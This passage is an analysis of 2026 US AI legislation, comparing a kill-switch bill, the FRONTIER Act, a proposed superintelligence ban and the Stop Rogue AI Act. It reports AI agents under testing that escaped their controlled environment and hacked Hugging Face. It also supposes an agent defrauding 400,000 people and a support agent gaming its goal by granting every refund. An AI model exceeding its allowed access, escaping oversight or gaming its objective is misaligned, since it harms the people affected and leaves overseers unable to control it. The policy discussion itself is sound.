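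None of the bill's triggers mentions a weapon. The bill refers to CBRN abilities only as one factor for the Secretary to consider when updating which companies it covers. The hypothetical debt-collecting agent that defrauded 400,000 people would almost certainly qualify, because its conduct was unintended, the damage was far above $100 million, and the bill doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The bill is weaker on misuse. If a person used a chatbot to develop a pathogen, the system might be openly doing what its user asked, and the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths before acting. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is better in that case because it depends on a risk rather than on something that has already happened.

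The fourth trigger could be far too broad. A customer-service program that learns to end calls quickly by granting every refund is pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over refunds, but the company would still have to file a report within 15 days.

The bill might not have covered the attack that made it famous, because all four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were being tested. The surviving draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so its writers could not have had the attack in mind. They presumably wanted to let testers provoke bad behaviour without having to report it. A regulator could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and that no tester had arranged for them to enter Hugging Face. Rewriting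 the exclusion to cover only behaviour that stays inside the test would remove the ambiguity.

Lieu used the attack, and the later disclosures by other companies, to argue for the bill. In *AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he says that Congress needs to finish it that year because advanced models are already carrying out unauthorised hacks. The attack also improved the reception of the FRONTIER Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says that a bipartisan bill this serious would not long ago have been a "pipe dream". The contents of the two bills did not come from the attack, since their sponsors had drafted most of the text beforehand.

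Trump's order instead lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered, and the director can include a new kind of cyber ability without waiting for Congress. That avoids the main weakness of a closed list. But this discretion applies only to cybersecurity, and the standard is classified, so outsiders can't check it.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, they announced a plan to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, their summary covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable enough to dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

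This definition covers almost all of the general capability concern. It doesn't depend on examples such as pathogens or cyberattacks, so a company couldn't escape it by solving one listed problem. But it would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on any system that "could be dangerous". If matching people at some tasks is enough, the ban already applies. If the standard is every task, a company might reach that standard only after the danger had arrived. The second part of the definition is even harder to enforce, because no one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

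A ban doesn't need a precise line if lawmakers are willing to draw it well short of the danger. They could limit training computation or use companies' existing thresholds for automated research. Either would be a proxy, and companies would soon argue about the proxy instead of superintelligence. The sponsors would have to accept that or give an official the power to decide, which the FRONTIER Act's drafters tried to avoid.

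Other responses were more modest. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill would have NIST develop guidelines for finding AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. The guidelines would be useful whatever harm an agent might cause, but they wouldn't have forced OpenAI to act on the alert of 27 June.

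On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. On 17 September, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained that Congress was again waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media. His priorities were cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators didn't intend.
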